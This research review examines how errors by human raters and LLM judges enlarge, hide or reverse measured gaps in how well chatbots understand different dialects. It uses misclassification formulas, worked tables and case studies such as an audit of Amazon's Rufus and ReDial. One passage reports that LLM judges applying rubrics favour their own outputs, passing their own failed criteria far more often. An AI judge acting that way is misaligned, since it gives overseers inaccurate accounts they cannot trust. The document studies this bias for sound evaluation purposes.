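# Judge and annotator bias when scoring whether AI models understood different groups of people

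## What is being scored, and who scores it

People write to AI chatbots in many varieties of a language, and a model may understand some people less well than others. To test this, evaluators collect requests from each group, run them through the model and compare how often it understood. A grader judges from each response whether the model understood the request. The grader is either a human rater or an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that evaluators prompt to grade another model's responses. Graders also misread people, and if a grader misreads one group more often than another, the reported difference between the groups is partly due to the grader's errors.

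Two graders can score the same reply differently because they understand the user's request differently. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app. On the product page for a jacket, they typed "this here jacket machine washable?" The sentence leaves out "is", as speakers of African American English (AAE) and Singaporean English commonly do. Rufus answered with links to other jackets. Suppose two graders score this reply. One takes the request for a search query and passes the reply because it lists jackets. The other reads a yes-or-no question about the jacket on the page and fails the reply. The second grader is right, because the researchers had started from the question "Is this jacket machine washable?"

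A grader can also make the opposite mistake and fail a response that understood the user. In South African English "just now" can mean "in a little while", as Frank noted in *Just Now* (1999), a mailing-list post that cites the Oxford Guide to English Usage. Suppose a user in Johannesburg asks for a reminder to phone her sister just now, and the assistant sets it for half an hour later. An American rater who doesn't know this usage may well fail the response, even though it gave her what she wanted.

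Several steps lie between a person's wish and a published number:

intended meaning → request → response → verdict → group rate → gap

The intended meaning is what the person who wrote the request wanted, as established by that person's own account or by a test of the outcome. The grader usually sees only the request and the response, so the grader must infer the intended meaning from the wording, which is the same skill being tested in the model. A group's understanding rate is the share of its requests that the model understood. The true gap is the difference between two groups' actual rates, and the measured gap is the difference between the rates obtained by averaging the grader's verdicts. If a model understood 90 of 100 requests from one group and 80 of 100 from another, the true gap is 10 points. If the grader wrongly passes six of the second group's 20 failures and makes no other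 mistakes, the measured gap is 4 points.

Understanding here means acting on the intended meaning. If Rufus had said that a hand-wash-only jacket was machine washable, it would have understood the question but answered it incorrectly. A model can also understand a user but condescend, refuse, or dispute the user's opinion. A warm, fluent reply can still misinterpret the question. Evaluators need to decide beforehand how to score clarifying questions, because "Can you provide more details?" is a sensible reply to a vague request but a failure when any speaker of the dialect would have understood the request.

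In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) draw on measurement theory from the social sciences and urge evaluators to separate debates about how a concept is defined from debates about the instruments that produce numbers for it, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules. Graders are among those instruments. The separation is useful here because two people who disagree about the jacket may have read the request differently or may hold different ideas of what counts as understanding. A better-informed grader settles only disagreements about how to read the request.

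### Graders and scoring formats

Wallach and colleagues consider three kinds of human grader, using the example of text that demeans social groups. Sociolinguists know the linguistic patterns, members of the groups have experience that others lack, and crowdworkers probably cost least but may need more training. Anyone who scores understanding faces the same choice. A crowd rater does paid tasks through an online platform. An expert has relevant training, for instance in linguistics. An in-group rater belongs to the group whose requests are being graded, based on a stated criterion such as fluency in the dialect, and an out-group rater does not. These labels can overlap. A Jamaican who takes surveys online is an in-group rater for Jamaican letters and an out-group rater for Scottish ones, but a crowd rater in both cases. Evaluators hope that in-group raters understand their group's requests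 better, but this needs to be tested. An LLM judge belongs to no group, and nobody can infer from its general ability how well it understands a particular group's requests.

The format of the verdict also matters. The simplest is yes or no. *Information Asymmetry across Language Varieties* (2026), a study of question answering in Cantonese and Mandarin and in Bavarian and German, used an LLM judge that received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and had to return one word. Even a one-word verdict can be wrong. When a model was asked which clubs Kazuaki Koezuka had played for, the judge returned "NO" even though the model named the same two clubs as the reference, with a comma in place of "and" and one character written differently.

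A judge that has a reference answer only has to compare two texts, which leaves it much less to interpret. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) used this method to test models on the German dialect of Mainz. Models had to define dialect words in Standard German, and a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, decided whether each definition matched one in a dictionary. The researchers checked 50 "match" and 50 "no match" verdicts by hand and found that all 50 "no match" verdicts were correct. Few requests in ordinary conversation have a reference answer, however.

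Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe three further formats for LLM judges, which human raters use too:

- In a rubric, the grader gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of several listed criteria.
- In direct assessment, the grader places one response on a numeric scale.
- In pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two responses.

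Only some of these yield an understanding rate. A pairwise choice identifies the better response, but both may show a misunderstanding. A scale needs a cut-off before anyone can count successes, and raters differ in what they count as a 3. Judges can still be biased when they apply a rubric, even though each criterion is narrow. On coding problems, where a program can check every criterion, Pombal and colleagues found that most judges were more likely to mark a failed criterion as passed when the output was their own than when it came from an unrelated model. For GPT-5, the ratio was about 20 to 1.

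Some evaluators use multiple-choice tests, which need no grader at scoring time. For *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), annotators from Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia wrote 2,607 questions about local expressions, and three experts in Chinese linguistics reviewed them. Eleven models averaged 60.9% on the Taiwanese questions and 31.5% on the Singaporean ones. Human test-takers scored 83.4% and 79.5%, so the Singaporean questions were not much harder for people, and the models' 29.4-point gap looks real. The scores still depend on the judgement of whoever decided what each expression means for the answer key. Picking a meaning from a list is also a different task from acting on a request, and is easier to score.

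### Three grader faults

The simplest error is misreading the request, as the first of the two invented graders did with the jacket. Ordinary words are the most likely to cause this, because a grader may not notice that they have a different meaning. Eriksson explains, in a guide for students coming to the United States, that "doubt" can mean "question" in Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi English. A grader who does not know this may read "I have a doubt about step two" as an objection and fail a reply that simply explains step two.

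A grader can also understand a request correctly and still mark it down for how it is written. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested for this tendency in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. Three language models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent, one in AAE and one in Standard American English, for traits such as politeness and articulation. When rating each tweet separately, all three scored the AAE versions lower on articulation, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the paired differences, a medium-sized effect. When the models rated both versions side by side, the differences mostly grew, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect rose by about half. Side-by-side scoring may therefore amplify a bias that is smaller when each text is scored separately.

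The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the tweets were not perfectly matched. Harvey and colleagues had earlier examined the same collection, in which crowdworkers wrote the Standard American versions. The crowdworkers were told to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons, but many also removed swear words they were supposed to keep. Profanity and informality, rather than dialect, may therefore explain some of the lower scores for politeness and articulation. The models also rated the tweets themselves, not a chatbot's replies to them, so it is unclear how a low opinion of the writer would affect the score for a reply. A grader might mark the reply down too, or excuse a poor reply because the request seemed muddled.

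The third fault is holding one group to a stricter or looser standard, without misreading the text or disliking its wording. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a safety judge, labelled a response in Hindi unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe although it lacked them too. Leniency matters most to a measured gap between groups when the judge is more lenient towards one of them. Pombal and colleagues make a similar distinction for self-preference. They count a judge that overrates everyone's outputs as lenient, and as biased towards itself only if it overrates its own by more.

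These faults can be hard to distinguish by the verdicts alone. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared LLM judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The native speakers' average scores ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while the judges' ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89. That difference alone could mean the judges' standards were too lenient for the worst text and too harsh for the best. But the judges also ranked the old GPT-2 above the much newer YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B on correctness of language, while the native speakers ranked GPT-2 lower. This suggests the judges could not read Bashkir well enough to assess its correctness. Each fault changes how often a grader passes responses where the model understood (its sensitivity) and fails those where it did not (its specificity), but a glossary that may fix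 a misreading will not fix a double standard.

### How two evaluations were graded

Harvey and colleagues did the grading themselves in their audit of Rufus. They took 30 questions that Amazon had published as examples of what shoppers might ask or had asked. They then used Multi-VALUE, a rule-based program that inserts documented grammatical features of a dialect into standard text, to produce versions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They made the originals and the dialect versions progressively less formal by removing capitals, then removing punctuation, then adding typos, and typed all 720 prompts into the app by hand.

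They marked whether each reply was unsure, meaning that Rufus asked for clarification or claimed to lack information, and whether it was incorrect. For questions about a particular product, a reply was correct if it pointed to relevant text on the product page. This is a good standard because anyone can look up that text. Replies to AAE, Indian and Singaporean prompts were incorrect significantly more often than replies to standard prompts. The clearest failure was the one in the jacket example. When a product question left out the verb "to be", Rufus searched for other products 25 times out of 36 (69%). When the question included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108 (6%).

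Grader bias is unlikely to explain that contrast, because graders can easily see when Rufus has searched for other products. The broader incorrectness figures measure understanding less precisely, because they also count false answers to questions that Rufus understood correctly. The audit also gives no figure for agreement between annotators.

The larger unchecked step comes before the response, when researchers turn the intended meaning into a request. The researchers knew the original question, but no speaker of the dialects confirmed that the rewritten prompts kept its meaning. When Multi-VALUE's developers built it, speakers checked only the grammar of its output, and they did not check its Singaporean English. Harvey and colleagues relied on their own judgement to discard some Appalachian prompts that had changed too much to keep the original meaning. They describe themselves as primary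 speakers of English at a large American university. They also caution that results from generated text are evidence of bias against text in a dialect, which is a narrower finding than bias against the people who speak it.

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used real people's writing and in-group raters. It studied GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are long out of date, but its grading is still instructive. The texts came in ten varieties of English: Standard American, Standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. The models replied to each text as if they had received it as a message. The researchers recruited raters through the survey platform Prolific, filtered them by nationality, asked about their experience with the variety and removed 14 who lacked it. Each variety had at least 11 raters, and no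 more than two rated any one reply.

The raters scored nine qualities on five-point scales. The comprehension item read, "To what extent does the response indicate that the input was fully understood?" Condescension, warmth and respect had separate items, which helped keep politeness out of the comprehension score. GPT-3.5's replies to the eight non-standard varieties scored 9% worse on comprehension than its replies to the two standard ones.

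For that figure, each rater judged the model against their own reading of a stranger's message. The writers took no part, so nobody could check whether a rater had understood a message better than the model did. The question is also about signs of understanding, which can mislead. In another part of the study, Fleisig and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 used a dialect word, it was often repeating one from the message, which a rater could easily mistake for understanding.

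The varieties differed in their raters and texts as well as in dialect. Each variety had its own panel, so if Jamaican raters are stricter than British ones, the 9% includes that difference. The standard varieties came from Reddit posts about cities, five of the others from private letters, and the Singaporean sample from text messages. A letter full of news about relatives is hard for any outsider to answer convincingly, whatever English it is written in. Because the panels had no messages in common and the wording was not matched across varieties, there is no way to tell how much of the 9% comes from the model, the raters or the texts.

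## How grader errors enlarge, hide or reverse a gap

A grader lowers a group's measured pass rate when it wrongly fails replies and raises it when it wrongly passes them. The effect on a gap between groups therefore depends on how many errors of each kind the grader makes in each group.

### The measured rate

Let θ (theta) be the true understanding rate for a group, q1 the grader's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. A reply can pass in two ways. Either the model understood the request (a share θ of replies) and the grader recognised this (a share q1 of those), or the model misunderstood (a share 1 − θ) and the grader missed it (a share 1 − q0 of those). Adding the two gives the measured rate, p:

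p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) applies this formula to LLM judges. Epidemiologists have long used the same reasoning for diagnostic tests that miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones.

Suppose a model understands 90% of requests from group A and 80% from group B, a true gap of 10 points. An LLM judge grades 1,000 replies to each group, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 for both. For group A, it passes 855 of the 900 replies where the model understood and 20 of the 100 where it did not, so the measured rate is 87.5%. For group B, it passes 760 of 800 and 40 of 200, so the measured rate is 80% and the measured gap is 7.5 points.

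The judge got Group B's rate exactly right despite making 80 mistakes, because its 40 wrong passes offset its 40 wrong failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The errors cancel out when the true rate is (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), which is 80% for this judge. Group A's true rate is above 80%, so the judge understates it.

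### Equal errors shrink a gap

The formula can also be written as p = θ(q1 + q0 − 1) + (1 − q0). The first bracket is Youden's J, a summary of grader quality that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups, the last term is the same for both and disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other:

measured gap = true gap × J

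Here J is 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75, and 0.75 times 10 points is 7.5.

*Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) discussed this result for comparisons of disease rates, such as between New York and Chicago, and credited it to work from 1956. Apart from sampling variation, error rates that are the same in both groups never create a gap or make one look larger than it is. They also preserve its direction as long as each type of error occurs less than half the time. An evaluator who knew that the error rates were equal could therefore treat 7.5 points as a lower bound on the true gap.

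Errors that are equally common in each group shrink the measured gap, which makes it harder to tell from chance. To detect the gap with this judge, an evaluator needs nearly twice as many requests per group as with a perfect grader.

The result also assumes that every request is assigned to the right group. Gullen and colleagues worked out the effect of wrong assignments. With two equal-sized groups and a 10% rate for every kind of error, in outcomes and in group membership, the measured difference is only 64% of the true one. Evaluators who guess a writer's group from a name risk such misassignments. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of LLMs that classify people by name, warns that with more than two groups and some names left unclassified, the errors can change the measured gap in either direction.

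Error rates may also differ between groups even if the judge is equally imprecise on every reply. According to IARC's *Information bias*, a handbook chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, dividing an imprecise continuous measure into categories can make error rates differ between groups. Something similar can happen in grading. Suppose a judge scores replies from 1 to 5, counts 4 and above as understanding, and is equally imprecise on every reply. If group B's requests lead to more borderline replies, the judge will put more of them on the wrong side of the cut-off and so make more errors on group B, even if it understands the group's dialect perfectly.

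### Errors that differ by group

Epidemiologists call misclassification differential when its rate depends on the group and non-differential when it does not. IARC gives the example of firefighters, who are likely to get more medical screening than the general population. Studies could find more prostate cancer among them for that reason alone.

In the table below, only the judge's errors on group B change. The true rates are still 90% and 80%, and the judge still measures group A at 87.5%.

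| Judge's errors on group B | Sensitivity for B | Specificity for B | Measured rate for B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on group A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 80.0% | 7.5 points |
| More wrong failures | 0.85 | 0.80 | 72.0% | 15.5 points |
| More wrong passes | 0.95 | 0.40 | 88.0% | −0.5 points |
| More of both | 0.85 | 0.40 | 80.0% | 7.5 points |

Sensitivity falls when the judge misreads a usage that the model interprets correctly. A judge that takes the South African "just now" to mean "immediately" will fail a reminder correctly set for half an hour later. If sensitivity falls to 0.85, the judge fails 120 of the 800 replies where the model understood group B, up from 40. The measured gap is then more than 1.5 times the true one.

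Specificity falls when the judge misreads the request in the same way as the model, which may happen if both learned from similar text. If both read "this here jacket machine washable?" as a search query, the judge passes a reply that lists other jackets. At a specificity of 0.40, it passes 120 of the 200 replies where the model misunderstood group B. This erases the 10-point gap and puts group B, which the model understands less well, half a point ahead.

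Specificity had to fall much further than sensitivity to change the measured rate by the same amount, because specificity applies only to the 200 misunderstood requests. A 10-point drop in sensitivity across the 800 understood requests adds 80 wrong failures, while it takes a 40-point drop in specificity to add 80 wrong passes among the other 200. The better the model understands a group, the more that group's measured rate depends on sensitivity.

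A specificity of 0.40 is plausible. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), LLM judges checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. They recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but less than 25% of invalid ones.

A judge that reads group B's dialect badly may well make both kinds of error more often. In the last row of the table, these errors cancel out, and the measured rates are identical to those in the first row. Readers couldn't tell from the published rates which judge was used, although one makes 80 mistakes per 1,000 replies to group B and the other makes 240.

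Fixing only one kind of judge error can therefore make the measured gap less accurate. Suppose an evaluator gives the judge in the last row a glossary, and the judge stops failing correct replies but still accepts the model's misreadings. The judge now makes fewer mistakes, but the measured gap moves from 7.5 points to −0.5, further from the true gap of 10.

Unequal errors can also produce a gap where there is none. If the model understood 90% of requests from both groups, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 for group B would measure 78.5% for group B and 87.5% for the other group, a gap of 9 points. The direction of the bias depends on which group has the worse errors. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports simulations in which sensitivity was 0.975 for vaccinated people and 0.925 for unvaccinated people. The typical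 estimated odds ratio for the vaccine's effect was 9% too high. When the two sensitivities were swapped, it was 4% too low.

Unequal errors are worse than equal ones for a comparison between groups. But any net error distorts a single group's rate, whether or not the errors are equal across groups. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of workplace hazards, distinguishes between comparisons and single rates for this reason. An evaluator who publishes both the rates and the gap needs to consider both the net error in each rate and the difference in errors between groups.

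### Distorted gaps in real data

Algorithms that identify dementia in large datasets have led researchers to overestimate disparities between racial and ethnic groups. The algorithms typically have higher sensitivity and lower specificity for Black and Hispanic older adults than for White ones, according to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Monetary Value of Informal Caregiving*. They find a larger share of the true cases in these groups and also wrongly flag a larger share of healthy people. Both differences raise the groups' measured dementia rates.

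Fiedler found that two LLM judges reversed a gap, although it was between two models rather than two groups of people. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points ahead by the answer key, but 12.7 points behind by one judge's verdicts and 11.5 points behind by the other's.

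The main difference was in sensitivity, which was about 0.75 for Gemma 3 and 0.98 to 0.99 for Qwen 2.5. The judges may have been following their instructions, which were to pass only reasoning that was "accurate and sufficient", and failed correct answers from Gemma 3 because it explained them too briefly. A difference in style would then have looked like a difference in ability. Similarly, if a model gives one group shorter replies, judges could wrongly conclude that it understood that group less well.

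Fiedler also found errors that cancelled out. On law questions, the true gap between the two models was 2.6 points, and one judge measured 2.5. That judge was barely better than guessing, with a J of 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other. If its error rates had been the same for both models, it would have shrunk the gap to about 0.4 points. Its error rates differed, and it happened to overestimate both models' scores by nearly the same amount, which left the gap almost unchanged.

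### Why more data does not help

A larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error, which would remain even in an infinitely large study, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*. For example, a judge that doesn't know what "just now" means will keep misreading it, however many requests it scores.

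More data can make a wrong result more convincing. When the judge measures a gap of 15.5 points and the true gap is 10, the 95% confidence interval with 100 requests per group runs from about 5 to 26 points, which includes the true gap. With 10,000 requests per group, it runs from 14.4 to 16.6 and excludes the true gap. The usual interval accounts only for random variation in which requests were sampled, and treats every verdict as correct.

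Running the same judge several times on each reply and averaging the scores removes errors that vary from run to run, but not a misreading that the judge repeats every time.

### Why high agreement can conceal the problem

Evaluators often justify using a judge by its overall rate of agreement with human labels. Suppose an evaluator checks the judge on 1,000 replies that people have labelled correctly, 950 from group A and 50 from group B. The judge agrees with 93.5% of the labels for group A. The next table adds group B, with the same four sets of errors.

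| Judge's errors on group B | Agreement on B | Overall agreement | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on group A | 92% | 93.4% | 7.5 points |
| More wrong failures | 84% | 93.0% | 15.5 points |
| More wrong passes | 84% | 93.0% | −0.5 points |
| More of both | 76% | 92.6% | 7.5 points |

Overall agreement varies by less than a point, while the measured gap ranges from 15.5 points to −0.5. One reason is that group B makes up only 5% of the sample. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) also found lower agreement for one group when it compared LLM judges with human annotators in several languages. Agreement was typically above 85%, but it was notably lower and more variable in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

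Reporting agreement separately for each group helps, but it is not enough. Agreement on group B is 84% both for the judge that enlarges the gap and for the one that reverses it. Agreement treats a wrong pass and a wrong failure alike, whereas in a measured rate they offset each other. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, expresses this as a signed error for each group, the share of wrong passes minus the share of wrong failures. The error in the gap is the difference between the two groups' signed errors:

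measured gap − true gap = signed error for A − signed error for B

For group A, the signed error is 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 points. For group B, it is −8 points with the judge that makes more wrong failures and +8 with the judge that makes more wrong passes. The measured gap is therefore 5.5 points too large with the first judge and 10.5 points too small with the second.

Crayton tested the effect of grader errors using six models that answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists. The study compared follow-up prompts, such as a neutral request to reconsider and a statement of confidence in the model's knowledge. An automatic scorer labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. It agreed with the reference labels on 92.4% of 288 replies, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. On 300 matched cases, the difference between the confident and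 neutral prompts was 9.3 points by the scorer's labels and 2.3 points by the reference labels.

The reference labels came from another LLM, so the experiment shows that two scorers can disagree about a gap, but not which is right. The set of 288 replies had only 48 per prompt, so the spread in false alarms could also be due to chance. The result on the matched cases is firmer, because the scorer's excess of 7 points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 12.8 and a second LLM rater also put the difference at 2.3.

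Breaking a judge's errors down by group can leave too few cases to estimate its error rates well. In the example, the model misunderstood in only about ten of the 50 replies from group B, so the estimate of the judge's specificity for that group rests on about ten verdicts. Crayton calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in false alarm rates takes about 292 such cases in each condition when the rates are around 20% to 30%.

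Graders' error rates do not always differ much between groups. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that LLM judges did better in European languages than in Asian and African ones, but *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found little difference between demographic groups of annotators. It compared an LLM's labels with individual people's ratings in three datasets, and none of 21 tests for a difference in error rates was significant after correction for multiple testing. The largest observed difference was still sizeable, with an error rate of 38% against Black evaluators' ratings and 23% to 30% against those of other ethnic groups. The tests also counted harsh and lenient errors together, so they could have missed an LLM that was too harsh by one group's standards and too lenient by another's.

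All these checks depend on correct labels. If the human raters don't know group B's usages either, they will fail the same good replies that the judge fails. The judge and the raters will then agree often on group B, and the judge's sensitivity will look higher than it is.

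## Recording what the requester meant

Readers can share a misreading, so their agreement cannot establish what a request meant. The standard has to come from the person who wrote the request, or from a test of whether the response did what that person wanted. A label for a text is first-party if the text's author provides it and third-party if a reader does.

### Intended and perceived sarcasm

The two kinds of label differ most visibly for sarcasm, because a sarcastic author doesn't mean the words literally. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. The users also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrased it plainly. One user had tweeted that staring into the fridge without choosing anything was a good way to diet, and explained that this was a joke about indecision. Tweets had to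 be at least 48 hours old, so that nobody could write one just to collect the fee, and a linguist removed those with unclear or unjustified explanations. That left 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets.

Three crowd raters then labelled each tweet in a test portion, and the majority label counted. The tweet authors' labels record intended sarcasm and the raters' labels record perceived sarcasm, to use the terms from *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019).

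| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author meant none | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were not meant that way. As graders, they had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.87, so Youden's J was 0.57. If their error rates were the same for two groups of authors, the difference they measured in how often the groups were sarcastic would be about 57% of the true difference.

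Readers from different backgrounds made different errors when judging sarcasm. For *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, Oprea and Magdy (2020) collected 240 tweets from British women and American men, all aged 25 to 34. Some readers shared the author's background, and others differed in age, gender and country. Young British women and American men over 45 caught about the same share of the British women's sarcasm, 63% and 62%. But the published figures imply that the young women saw sarcasm in about 11% of the non-sarcastic tweets, and the older men in about 25%. Readers who shared the American men's background also judged their tweets better overall, but that difference could be due to chance.

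Some of the difference came from missing context. When readers opened the tweets on Twitter and could look at the author's profile and other posts, the two groups' overall scores on the British women's tweets no longer differed significantly. British women over 45 still did worse than younger ones. A grader who sees only a request and a response is in the same position as the readers who saw only the tweet.

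Sarcasm is unusually easy to miss, so these error rates don't carry over to requests for reminders or recipes. But Li, Zhou and colleagues found in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) that readers also misjudge writers' emotions.

### Asking the author

Some authors state their intention as they write. Many Reddit users end a sarcastic comment with "/s", and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tasks for LLMs, uses those tags as the answer key for a sarcasm test. Researchers don't have to pay for these labels, but people probably add them mostly when they expect to be misread. None of the tweets in iSarcasm had a hashtag such as #sarcasm, so a collection built from hashtags would have missed all of its sarcastic tweets.

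Chatbot users don't label their requests with what they meant, so an evaluator has to recruit people and ask them. The best time to ask is after the person has sent the request and before the reply appears. Someone who writes out a goal first may word the request more clearly than usual, and someone who has already seen the reply may adjust the goal to fit it. Waiting longer also means relying on memory. Some of the tweets in iSarcasm dated from 2008, so the people who wrote them were explaining them a decade later.

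People may also not know exactly what they want. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?", which could come from someone who is pregnant, sleeps badly or is just curious. The study found many such underspecified queries in widely used benchmarks and warns that they can lead to arbitrary verdicts. It supplies the missing context by attaching synthetic follow-up questions and answers to the queries. These make verdicts more consistent but don't reveal what any real person wanted. An evaluator who has access to the requester can ask them the follow-up questions instead. If the requester has no preference, the evaluator should record that and accept several readings.

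Evaluators can also have the requester grade the response directly. This takes account of wishes that are hard to put into words, but it is expensive because requesters have to come back for every new model, whereas a written goal can be reused. Requesters are also prone to hindsight bias. Someone who asked for "something light for dinner", meaning low in calories, may be delighted with a recipe for a quick salad full of oil and cheese and say that the model understood.

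Satisfaction is a poor measure of understanding for other reasons too. A user may dislike an accurate "no" or like a friendly answer to a question they didn't ask. It helps to ask separately "Did the reply try to do what you asked?" and "Were you happy with it?" The requester should be able to see their written goal when answering the first question.

### Giving the writer a goal

Evaluators can avoid asking what a request meant by assigning the goal themselves. For example, they might ask participants to find out whether a jacket can go in the washing machine, and let them word the question themselves. If members of two groups receive the same goal, their requests form matched pairs without anyone having to translate them.

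The main risk is artificial wording. People tend to reuse the words of their instructions, so a goal written in standard English makes everyone more likely to write in standard English. A picture of the jacket and a washing machine would leave them freer to choose their own words. Participants also have nothing at stake, and may write more carefully, or more playfully, than they would for themselves. They can also misunderstand the goal. If a participant misreads the instructions and asks about dry cleaning, a model that answers the actual request will fail by the evaluator's standard. Asking participants to restate the goal afterwards catches some of these cases.

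### Tasks with checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can check the result. In *One Language, Many Gaps*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) used such tasks to build ReDial, which pairs 1,216 prompts in Standardized English with versions in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), another name for AAE. The prompts came from seven benchmarks in coding, mathematics, logic and planning. Thirteen people who identified themselves as proficient AAVE speakers rewrote them. They had to make each prompt sound natural without changing numbers, units, names or code examples. Those who rewrote the coding tasks had a background in computer science.

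A coding answer passes if the program passes its tests, and a mathematics answer passes if it matches the known result. Nobody has to interpret the request to score the answers, so a grader who misreads AAVE cannot distort the scores. Averaged over 13 models, the pass rate was 59.7% for the standard prompts and 52.9% for the AAVE versions. Those models are now old, but *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) ran a modified ReDial on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, and still found a gap in every model family.

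Some failures were plainly misunderstandings. GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" for a general remark and did not give the function that name. A wrong answer is weaker evidence of misunderstanding when the model also has to solve a problem. On the planning tasks, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 78.3% in standard English to 31.2% in AAVE. When the prompts also told it to reason step by step, the rates were 76.2% and 66.2%. The added instruction didn't change the wording of the tasks, so an inability to read AAVE can't explain most of the original 47-point gap. The dialect may have affected how thoroughly the model worked through the problem. That would still disadvantage the user, but the pass rate doesn't measure how often the model understood the prompt.

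Checkable tasks also leave out most of what people ask chatbots for. No test program can check whether a model understood a request for a joke, for advice about a quarrel, or for a message that should sound firm but not rude. These requests depend more on tone and shared background, so dialect may matter more for them. ReDial's writers also started with finished textbook-style prompts in the editing box and changed them. The results are sometimes odd, such as a formal logic exercise phrased in AAVE. A speaker may find every phrase natural but never type such a prompt into a chatbot.

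### How the "same meaning" can go wrong

Even with a perfect answer key, a comparison between dialects can mislead if the paired prompts differ in meaning or content. In one of ReDial's published samples, the standard version has bears in zoos that "are not wild", while the AAVE version has "ain't considered wild". A bear could be wild without anyone considering it so, and in a logic problem that difference can change the answer, which could make a model look worse at AAVE. In a coding sample, the AAVE version explains why an example returns "False" and the standard version does not, which could make a model look better at AAVE. AAVE speakers, other readers and GPT-4o had checked both pairs.

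Other researchers start from real dialect text and translate it into standard English. Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) made 2,019 tweet pairs this way for *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, and Kondapally and colleagues and others later used them. The crowdworkers who translated the tweets had to be in the United States and have an approval rating above 97%, but did not have to know AAVE.

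If a translator misreads a tweet, the misreading becomes part of the meaning that the two versions supposedly share. The same would happen if an American translated the South African request for a reminder "just now" as a request for one "immediately". A model that understood both versions would set the reminders for different times, and an evaluator who trusted the translation would mark the correct reply to the South African as a failure.

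Groenwold and colleagues recognised this risk and had AAVE speakers check 156 random pairs. Native speakers judged 90% of the pairs equivalent, and people who switch between AAVE and standard English judged 95% equivalent. If the native speakers' rate holds across all 2,019 pairs, about 200 do not match. If an evaluator graded every reply against the standard version, a model that understood everyone perfectly could score 100% on standard English and only 90% on AAVE.

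The rule to remove emoticons also removed some of the meaning. In the example that Groenwold and colleagues gave the translators, a woman whose husband is out celebrating writes that she is going to bed alone and adds a sad face. The sample translation leaves out the sad face, so a reply wishing her a peaceful evening suits the translation better than the original.

Researchers can instead write both versions themselves. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used 35 pairs, made by adding features from a documented list, such as leaving out "is" or using "ain't". This tightly controls what differs, but it can miss differences beyond grammar. Lin and colleagues found that AAVE speakers also chose different phrases, such as "wrap it up" for "encode the answer". When they used rules to insert AAVE grammar into the standard prompts, most of the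 models they tested lost less accuracy than on the versions by AAVE speakers. Rules may therefore understate the gap, although some of the extra loss could come from changes of meaning like the one in the bear example.

### Checking a matched pair

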